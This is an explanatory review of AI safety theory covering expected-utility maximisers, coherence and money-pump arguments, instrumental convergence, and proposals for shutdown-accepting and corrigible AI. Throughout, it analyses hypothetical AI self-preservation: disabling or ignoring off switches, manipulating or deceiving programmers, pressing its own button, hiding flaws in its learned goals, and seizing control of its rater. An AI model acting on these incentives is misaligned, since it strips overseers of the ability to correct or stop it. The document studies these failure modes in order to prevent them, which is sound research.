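# Safety without goal-directed behaviour: norm-following, corrigible and bounded AI as alternatives to expected-utility maximisers

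## Why a superintelligence was expected to maximise a utility function

In the literature on AI risk, a superintelligence is a system whose reasoning far exceeds that of any human. Between about 2008 and 2016, much of the writing on how to make one safe described it as an expected-utility maximiser. A utility function assigns every possible outcome, or every possible history, a number for how much an agent prefers it. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. On this view, safety means finding the right utility function, because the machine will pursue whatever function it has more skilfully than anyone can oppose it.

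The expectation that a superintelligence would maximise a utility function came mainly from three writers. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced systems of any design would come to represent their goals as utility functions. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different goals would do similar, often dangerous things to achieve them. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky (2016) turned the expectation into a list of research problems. In the transcript, published as *AI Alignment* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where he worked, he sets aside Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics because "they're not a utility function, and what we need is a utility function".

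It matters whether a capable system has to maximise a utility function, because some other designs may be easier to make safe.

### Expected utility and the four axioms

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected-utility theory does the same sum with two changes. Utilities replace the money, since people and machines may care about other things, and the agent's own degrees of belief replace the objective chances, which it usually doesn't know. The expected utility of an action a is then

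EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief that s is the true state, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state.

Why should any agent choose this way? The classic answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. Take an agent that likes cherries more than bananas and bananas more than apples. The theorem places four conditions, or axioms, on such preferences:

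- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. It always has an answer.
- Transitivity: since it prefers cherries to bananas and bananas to apples, it prefers cherries to apples.
- Continuity: a gamble between a cherry and an apple beats a certain banana if the cherry is likely enough, and loses to the banana if the apple is likely enough.
- Independence: since it prefers a cherry to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss between a cherry and an apple to a coin toss between a banana and an apple. The apple half is the same in both and makes no difference.

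An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function u. In the notation of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω), where the sums run over the outcomes ω. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

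We can build the utility function by hand. We assign the apple a utility of 0 and the cherry a utility of 1. We then offer the agent a choice between a guaranteed banana and a gamble that yields a cherry with probability p and otherwise an apple, and raise p until the agent is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. If it is 0.6, the banana's utility is 0.6. Independence then lets us replace every banana in a more complicated lottery with that gamble, so any lottery over the three fruits is equivalent to a single gamble between a cherry and an apple. The agent will keep its banana if offered a 50 per cent chance of a cherry, but will trade it for a 70 per cent chance.

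None of this determines which fruit the agent should like, or requires any numbers inside the agent. In Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), for example, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget wants only to save as many lives as possible. Apart from slight complications with options too large for his budget, he must take the options that cost less than some constant price per life, say $500,000, and refuse those that cost more. Otherwise he could save more people by moving the same money around. Yet he may find pricing lives repugnant and never think of a figure. If none of his options costs between $500,000 and $600,000 a life, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

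### Money pumps

The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms, so using it to make predictions about machines requires a reason to think that they would satisfy them. The usual reason is that an agent that violates the axioms will lose something it values. Writers on AI call arguments of this kind coherence arguments, and the simplest is the money pump.

Suppose our agent still prefers bananas to apples and cherries to bananas, but also prefers apples to cherries, so its preferences run in a circle. It starts with an apple and a dollar, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader sells it a banana for the apple and one cent, then a cherry for the banana and another cent, then an apple for the cherry and a third cent. The agent has an apple again, but only 97 cents, and the trader can repeat the cycle until it has lost 99 cents after thirty-three rounds.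 Nobody deceived the agent, and each swap was an improvement by its own preferences.

The same trick works, less obviously, against an agent that breaks independence. In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky used a pair of choices that go back to the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, $5 million has utility 1 and $1 million has utility x, the first preference requires x > 0.9, while the second requires 0.5x < 0.45, so x < 0.9.

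Someone can extract money from a player with both preferences because the second choice is the first with a coin toss in front of it. On tails the player gets nothing, and on heads the player gets the first choice. Before the toss, a switch is set to "$1 million", and the player pays a cent to move it to "90 per cent chance of $5 million". If the coin lands heads, the player faces the first choice, prefers the certain million, and pays another cent to move the switch back, losing two cents to return to the original setting. If it lands tails, the player has lost the first cent for nothing.

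### The chain from intelligence to danger

With these pieces in place, the argument that shaped the early field has four steps.

1. A superintelligent system will not be exploitable: nobody will be able to lead it through trades that leave it worse off by its own lights.
2. A system that is not exploitable behaves as an expected-utility maximiser.
3. An expected-utility maximiser will, for almost any utility function, try to stay switched on, keep its goals unchanged and gain resources. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals.
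4. A superintelligence with those subgoals is dangerous unless its utility function is right.

The steps are independent enough that one can accept some and reject others, and critics have done so.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on his paper, makes the plainest case for unexploitability. He argued that markets and natural selection punish irrational behaviour only when some competitor is currently exploiting it. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own code can also remove weaknesses that nobody has found yet. The limit of that process is a perfectly rational economic agent.

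Bostrom accepted most of the rest but was less convinced by this. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. His remark is about incoherent probabilities, but it seems to apply equally to cyclic preferences among fruits when nobody offers to trade. Yudkowsky concedes in his essay that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he argues that a superintelligence's remaining errors would be too subtle for humans to notice, so it would look coherent to us. His reply is about how we should model such a machine, and it doesn't explain much about how the machine works.

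Bales has examined the step from unexploitable to maximiser most carefully, and he concludes that it fails as it stands. The theorem needs all four axioms, so the argument needs a money pump against an agent that violates any one of them. Nobody has one for continuity. Suppose an agent dreads some outcome so much that no chance of a gain makes up for any risk of it. It will pay a cent to remove a 10 per cent risk of the outcome, the same cent to remove a 0.01 per cent risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. That looks odd, but the agent has no guaranteed loss, since each payment removes a real risk. Bales thinks that more careful versions of the argument may survive. The completeness axiom is also in dispute, as in Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) credits Rohin Shah with a different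 worry, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the conclusion may not rule anything out.

In his essay, Yudkowsky appeals to several results besides von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. One is the complete class theorem, under which any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian reasoning from some starting beliefs or does strictly worse than a rule that does. He grants that his own demonstrations are intuitive arguments, not proofs. He argues that many theorems lead to the same structure, and that no rival to expected utility has comparable support.

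Omohundro illustrated instrumental convergence with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot wins no more games if someone switches it off, so an action that prevents this scores higher than one that permits it. It would also win fewer games if someone changed its goal, and it would play better with more computers. Survival and extra hardware therefore serve its chess goal, even though nobody programmed it to seek them. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom lists five convergent subgoals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Gallow describes Bostrom as humble about what a superintelligence would want but confident about the means it would use.

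Giving a maximiser a modest goal doesn't obviously limit what it does. Yudkowsky's example is a robot whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, and each extra bucket slightly raises the probability, so the robot keeps pouring. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that must produce exactly 32 paperclips, which can go on acquiring resources to count them again. It would stop only if something else had higher expected utility.

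Both men allowed for exceptions. An agent may change its own goals to win the trust of trading partners, and one that lacks efficient technology, or faces rivals of equal strength, may not find it worthwhile to grab resources. More recent critics doubt the general claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that Gallow accepts some convergent subgoals but not power-seeking, and that the philosopher David Thorstad finds the existing formal theorems too weak to support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney himself draws a utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks what a maximiser with that function would do in a finite tree of choices. He finds that power is a convergent subgoal, but often one cannot say which of two options gives the agent more power without knowing its goals, and in those cases convergence can't be used to predict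 its choice. The prediction is stronger where an agent has a real chance of near-total power, which is the case the early writers had in mind. All of this assumes that the agent is a maximiser. Tarsney calls that assumption substantive and doubts the usual defence of it.

Convergent subgoals alone don't make an agent dangerous, because an agent that has them might be welcome if its final goals are good. Bostrom therefore adds the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A machine whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi might cooperate with people for years because cooperation yields more decimals, but it would stop as soon as it expected to gain more from getting rid of people. The cauldron example shows how a goal can go wrong without malice. The person who wants the cauldron full also cares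 about the floor, the furniture and anyone standing nearby, but the robot's utility function leaves them out. Tarsney adds that the argument needs the premise that designers can't be confident before release that they have trained the bad tendencies out, and he is unsure whether that is true.

Bostrom's argument depends less on the axioms than Omohundro's does. It applies to an agent that has final goals about the future and is skilled enough at finding ways to achieve them. Such an agent could have a few incoherent preferences and still resist being switched off. So a gap in the money-pump argument doesn't by itself show that a superintelligence would be safe. It removes one reason to think that intelligence must bring such goals with it, but a superintelligence might still acquire them some other way.

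### Training, and the alternatives

Training is the most obvious other way a system could come to maximise a utility function. Omohundro said that his argument held whether engineers built a system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn their behaviour through training, and descriptions of the alternatives to maximisers use terms from that process. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that a system uses to choose an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the developers' software gives a system's actions a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. Training often runs in episodes, which are stretches of activity with a fixed end, after which no further reward counts. For a chess program, an episode might be one game, with a reward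 of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

Levine points out that reinforcement learning builds a numerical objective into training, and that competition may favour agents that look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. Neither argument relies on a proof about rational preferences. But he warns against treating the reward as the trained system's utility function. The reward shapes the policy during training, but the finished system often pursues something else, especially in environments unlike those it was trained in.

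Several proposals abandon the maximiser or change what it maximises over. Norm-following AI would learn what a group expects its members to do and not do, and act within those limits. Corrigible AI would be stably disposed to accept correction and shutdown, without needing a term in a utility function that makes shutdown worthwhile. AI services would each deliver a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources and time. Myopic training would reward a system only for the present step or episode, so that training never favours plans for later ones. Agents with incomplete preferences would have no preference between an earlier shutdown and a later one, and so no reason to give up anything to influence when they are shut down. Predictors would estimate what is true or likely without preferring any outcome.

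## Making a utility maximiser accept shutdown, 2014 to 2017

The earliest technical work on shutdown looked for a utility function that would make a maximiser let people switch it off. *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), gave this property its name. Three of its four authors worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper was first released in October 2014, when MIRI's *New paper* (2014) said it described "a new problem area".

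They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, although most goals would give it reasons to resist. A corrigible system must do at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
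4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agent it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues rejected the obvious approach of adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button. If the programmers meant to give the agent a different goal, the agent still gains from misleading them, and a penalty would only make it search for ways to mislead them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They thought it a mistake to build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search is expected to fail. They likened the penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread, which they considered the wrong way to fix the design.

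### Two utility functions and a button

They then reduced the problem to a small case in which the agent takes one action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a final action. One utility function, U_N, covers normal operation and is the programmers' first, possibly flawed, attempt to write down what they want. Another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent shuts down after a press, neither prevents nor causes a press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise maximises U_N.

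The simplest combination applies U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth c, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 5 + 0.5c. If it can disable the button and lose only 1 unit of utility, it gets 9 for certain, so it will disable the button whenever c is below 8. If it can ensure a press, it will do so whenever c is above 10. The safe range is therefore 8 to 10, and it narrows as the agent loses less by disabling the button, until only c = 10 is left. Setting c too high may be worse than setting it too low, because an agent that can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it.

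The designers also cannot set c to 10, because the value of normal operation changes over time. For example, an agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown than it had when the designers chose c.

Utility indifference is a way of recalculating the number. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced it with the example of an AI wired to explosives, with a person's finger on the detonator. If the AI values its own destruction as highly as getting away with its plan, it gains nothing by seizing the detonator first. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their button. For a first action a, the agent's utility is

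U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a], and E[X | Y, a] means the average value of X that the agent expects if it does a and Y happens.

The correcting term f(a) is the utility the agent would have expected without a press, minus the utility it expects from U_S. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 1, f is 9 and the agent expects 10 with or without a press. If a lottery win raises the value of normal operation to 100, f rises to 99. Before a press, the agent will therefore give up no utility to make one more or less likely. After a press, it still does whatever U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down, because f doesn't depend on its final action.

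### The failures of indifference

The same calculation causes the trouble. Because the two cases have equal expected utility, the agent's score for any first action a is E[U_N | no press, a]. U_S doesn't affect this score, so the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists "ignorance" of shutdown as a separate approach, and credits Armstrong with showing that it is equivalent to indifference in a certain sense.

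An agent that plans this way has no reason to keep a button working. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that halts the machines after a press takes a little longer to write, so it yields 9.9 under U_N, while software that ignores the button yields 10. If somebody presses the button and the machines keep running, the result is a disaster, and U_S is −1,000 instead of 1. But f rises from 8.9 to 1,010 to compensate, so the agent expects 9.9 from the safe software and 10 from the dangerous software whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore writes the dangerous software, however large the disaster and however little time it saves. For the same reason, it will not repair a broken button if the repair takes any time.

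Soares and colleagues doubted that a small change to the formula would fix this. They had asked for an agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button, and such an agent won't use any resources to make sure it can shut down. They also couldn't say how much it should use. An agent that must preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

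They also found that an indifferent agent may press its own shutdown button. Suppose that under U_N a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. But the agent could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the correcting term gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though it has no effect on the coin. By the same reasoning, the agent would remove an arm that pressed the button after heads. If the programmers tend to shut it down when things are going well according to U_N, it has an incentive to change the programmers.

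Armstrong's original version partly protected against this by tying the correction to an event whose probability stays constant, such as a quantum measurement, and comparing only worlds with the same history up to that event. He warned that the calculation could end in zero divided by zero if the agent learned beforehand that one result was impossible, and that an AI that rewrites itself might undermine the point of the scheme in other ways. Soares and colleagues say that a later version by Armstrong removes the incentive to build unstoppable successors, but that its agents still act as if they had false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

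Even a perfect formula would need a definition of shutdown. If an agent halfway through constructing a building stopped controlling its machinery at once, it could endanger people nearby. But dismantling the work might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to improve on indifference. Their robot is still an expected-utility maximiser, but it maximises the human's utility and is unsure what the human values. It can therefore treat the human's use of the switch as evidence about whether its plan is good.

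The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot gives the action a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20, and the human knows which it is.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
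|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 6 more than the next best option because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for the general result in decision theory that free information never lowers expected value. The robot has to believe that the human's choice depends on how good the action is, because it gains nothing by deferring if it thinks the switch goes off at random.

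The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. With a 0.95 probability that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5, a gain of 1. At 0.99 the gain is 0.2. A robot that is certain the action is good expects 10 whether it acts or defers, so it has no reason to either keep the switch or disable it.

Human error gives the robot a reason to disable its off switch. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the action is worth, then deferring is worth 6 − 14e at the original odds, and the robot defers as long as the human errs less than about 43 per cent of the time. The robot that is 95 per cent confident defers only if the error rate is below about 9.5 per cent, and the certain robot bypasses the human if there is any chance of a mistake. Bypassing the human may be what we want in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the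 example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms for several models of human error that a robot facing an imperfect human will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is then

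Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how fast that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when it is unsure of the action's value and the human's decision is sensitive to that value. It stops deferring when its best guess strongly favours one choice and the human is likely to overrule it.

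Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants defers more and achieves less. The loss grows with the number of actions it must choose between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game the human is the only source of information. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an uncertain agent might not value learning at all, and that even if it does, it might not learn our actual preferences.

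The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion code was written for. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth +5 on the new system but crashes the old one, at −5. All four combinations are equally likely. If the AI always asks first, the human does best to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 7/4. Both players are rational and have the same payoffs, yet their best plan has the AI sometimes act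 without asking the human. Giving the human more information can also make the AI defer less often.

### A robot that is wrong about its task

All of this assumes that the robot has the right kind of uncertainty. Suppose the true odds are still 0.6 and 0.4, but the designers have given the robot a prior, or starting belief, that the action is certainly good. The robot then expects 10 from an action that is worth −2 on average. Pressing the switch can't change this belief, because the robot gives zero probability to the action being bad, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

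Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a single wrong sign can have the same effect. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game.) In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers have mistakenly written a plus instead of the minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ and can learn from the human, but nothing it could learn would make the safe action look better. In the 5 per cent of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, it loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, while the other cases can add at most 1.9, so the average result is negative.

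Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can achieve an average of 0.9, but only until the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey then tried two patches. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy robots shut down too, so no work gets done. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off, for example because the robot can use the button's hardware for something else.

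Soares and colleagues had described a cruder case before the off-switch game. An AI that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction, but is unsure what satisfies them, will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It will still resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

Carey's objection is more serious than the one about human error, because a shutdown button matters most when the designers have made some other mistake. He proposed a small shutdown module whose code people could verify. It would override the rest of the system, and the system would have a slight incentive to keep it. He thought such a design was feasible within CIRL but didn't produce one.

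### Shutdown as the only goal

Soares and colleagues counted it as a failure if an agent sought its own shutdown. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building such an agent on purpose. Shutdown would be its only final goal, and its designers would block it from shutting down until it had done useful work. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, so the goal would also work as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

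They argue that shutdown is easier to define, and to reward in training, than something like human flourishing. They also think it less likely to lead to endless precautions, because an AI that has shut down can't keep checking that it succeeded, whereas one that has made its paperclips can keep recounting them. Training could still go wrong. The AI might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Or it might regard every copy of itself as part of itself, and do enormous damage to make sure all of them were gone.

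The main objection is that if people control the button, the AI's quickest way to get it pressed may be to deceive, threaten or harm them. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such a failure at least ends in shutdown, after which the designers can try again. If an AI that should draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, the designers can give the next version a slow shutdown, which first cuts its computing power until it can't manipulate anyone. This seems adequate for disturbing pictures, but much less so for an AI that could do something irreversible before anyone reached the button, and Goldstein and Robinson leave open the possibility that no set of obstacles would work for a superintelligence. They also concede that their AI might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. In that case it would let people turn it off but not alter it, which meets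 only half of the first requirement from 2015.

### Agents that are not maximisers

The theorems in *Corrigibility* (2015) concern agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility under particular formulas, and don't show that every utility function fails. Soares and colleagues concluded only that perhaps no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work. In the online post *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this*, a researcher who published a 2019 paper reports that he constructed an agent and proved that, under stated boundary conditions, it meets six requirements, five of them from *Corrigibility*.

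Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, though they didn't know what could replace it. Their results don't guarantee that abandoning it would help. They observed that simple programs are easy to shut down, and that the problem arises once an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating its programmers. A skilled planner with a few incoherent preferences could consider the same options.

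Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, later proved that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether their shutdown button is pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that further premises are needed to show that such an agent would ignore an urgent request to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and the agent may also care about respecting it. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The proofs can't establish whether trained systems would obey in the same way, and answering that question partly requires shutdown tests on language models. The proofs also don't rule out a system that accepts correction as a general disposition, without first calculating whether correction serves its goals. Paul Christiano proposed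 this kind of corrigibility in 2017.

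## Corrigibility as a disposition instead of a utility term, from 2017

Christiano's idea of corrigibility grew out of an essay he posted in December 2014, two months after MIRI released its paper on the shutdown button. He observed that people thinking about AI safety mostly assumed machines would be goal-directed and asked how to make their goals agreeable. He asked whether a useful machine had to be goal-directed.

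### Choosing each act by approval

His alternative was the approval-directed agent. He imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. At chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think best, whereas an ordinary chess engine plays the moves that win, including some whose point Hugh would never see.

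This approach has Arthur do only what looks good to both it and Hugh, which limits the quality of its decisions to that of the weaker of the two. Christiano proposes improving them together, starting with a weak AI and an unaided human, then giving the human better AI assistants as the system grows more capable. But mistakes should do less damage under this approach. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur just does careless work and Hugh soon notices, whereas a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error.

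Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, Arthur is about to drive across a bridge. It thinks that the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh rates an unnecessary detour at 0.995, because it wastes only a few minutes, the detour's expected rating is just over 0.995 and Arthur takes it. The ratings therefore serve partly as a utility function, and Arthur maximises a number. But that number measures Hugh's opinion of the present act, and Arthur doesn't plan to raise the ratings it will get next year.

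Christiano concedes that a search through enough actions may still find one whose description misleads Hugh into approving it. He wants the overseer to be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, and he wants Arthur's internal steps to depend on Hugh's approval as well. If Arthur makes a calculation only when Hugh would approve of it, Arthur won't look for errors in Hugh's ratings.

He later grouped this design with two similar ones under the name act-based agents. The other two are an imitation learner, which does what the user would tell it to do, and a narrow value learner, which does what the user would prefer it to do. All three serve the user's short-term preferences, meaning what the user would want done next after thinking it over. None of them has much more foresight than its user.

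### Why such an agent would accept correction

In June 2017, Christiano argued that an act-based agent will be corrigible as long as its overseer wants it to be. People want their machines to stop when they press the off button, and not to lie to them. An agent that serves those preferences stops because the overseer now prefers that it stop. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to treat the button as evidence about its plan, and nobody has to balance its incentives exactly, as utility indifference requires.

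Omohundro acknowledged that an agent might accept changes to its utility function if it had preferences about that function, but he presented this case as somewhat pathological. Christiano expected the case to be normal for powerful AI, because overseers care whether their systems resist modification.

The agent could be wrong about what its overseer prefers. Christiano thinks it needs only a rough understanding of people to predict that they would object to being killed or misled. He also argues that recognising deception in a proposed action is easier than inventing it, so an agent clever enough to deceive its overseer should be clever enough to predict the objection. Yudkowsky was unconvinced, and suggested that a system trained to predict human approval might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises some notion of utility, then kill its users because it had learned that notion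 slightly wrong. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction about people, and that the real disagreement is about how hard it would be for a machine to notice that.

Carey, whose wrong-sign example showed how the off-switch game can fail, raised a more specific worry. A rough model of approval may be good enough for choosing among ordinary human actions, but an agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval will tend to find strange ones, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Christiano's remedies only partly address this, since they depend on keeping the search weak compared with the overseer.

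### The basin of attraction

Christiano also claimed that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so that a system that starts close enough to it will move closer. An ordinary agent builds successors that share its own preferences, so any error in those preferences persists, whereas a corrigible agent builds successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. If this is right, designers only have to get close enough that the system helps them with the rest, rather than specify human values exactly.

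A toy model shows what the claim depends on. The numbers are purely an illustration. Let e be a system's deviation from full corrigibility, and let each new version have deviation

e − (0.5 − e)e + 0.02.

The middle term is the correction that the system and its overseers make together, which turns into resistance once e passes 0.5. The 0.02 is new error from each round of training. The tipping point is about 0.46. A system that starts below it, at 0.30, goes to 0.26, 0.22 and 0.18, and eventually settles near 0.04. A system that starts above it, at 0.50, goes to 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.68, and keeps getting worse.

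The basin exists only if each round adds no more than 0.0625 of fresh error. Above that, even a system that starts out perfectly corrigible drifts away. If each round adds 0.05, the tipping point falls to about 0.36 and the deviation settles near 0.14. The claim therefore depends on both a good starting point and overseers who remove error faster than training adds it.

Real systems can also go wrong in many directions. Christiano grants that some tiny changes to a mind would ruin its corrigibility, but hopes designers can build systems in which the likely changes are harmless. The deviation is also hard to measure. Overseers can correct what they observe, but two systems with different motives may behave identically in every test. Christiano accepts that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations and proposes adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that cause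 failures and train the system on them.

### Does competence work against corrigibility?

More fundamentally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning, which involves predicting what will happen, looking for obstacles to a goal and finding ways round them. Training a system to solve hard problems strengthens this kind of reasoning, and a person who wants to halt the work is another obstacle. Yudkowsky compares the task to training a system on arithmetic until it has learned the general rules, then training it to make an exception for 222 + 222 and answer 555. The exception may hold on familiar problems, but he expects it to fail on new ones. In the toy model, this would mean that every gain in competence adds new error, perhaps more than anyone can remove.

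Christiano and Yudkowsky both suspect that corrigibility has a simple core. Yudkowsky would not rely on it unless people could write that core down and check it, because a principle that looks safe in a weak system might have extreme consequences when a much smarter one reconsiders it. Christiano doubts that a system would consider corrigibility as an explicit principle. He wants people to supervise the individual steps of the system's reasoning, so that corrigibility shapes how it thinks rather than being a rule it could reinterpret.

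In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo suggested that a system could plan skilfully while aiming at properties of its plans, such as deference to a human, instead of outcomes in the world. In Rohin Shah's summary, Yudkowsky's view is that such minds are possible, but these restrictions tend to weaken reasoning, so the first very capable systems probably won't have them. Shah was more optimistic. He thought a restriction that eventually fails might still raise the level of intelligence at which a system becomes dangerous, which could leave people enough time to use weaker systems to make the world safer.

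The objection seems strongest where the system has a separate goal that correction would interfere with. It is weaker against an agent whose only aim is to act as its overseer wants, because an instruction to stop doesn't conflict with that aim. But this holds only if training produced that aim and not a close substitute. An agent that aims for high ratings instead, for example, has a reason to seize control of the person who gives them.

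### Corrigibility as the single target

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher working independently on this project, agrees with much of Christiano's view but doubts that corrigibility will emerge from training a system to satisfy people's preferences. Suppose the system learns a version of those preferences that gives too much weight to happiness. A corrigible system would reveal the flaw, but doing so might lead people to make changes that leave them less happy, so the flawed preferences give the system a reason to keep quiet.

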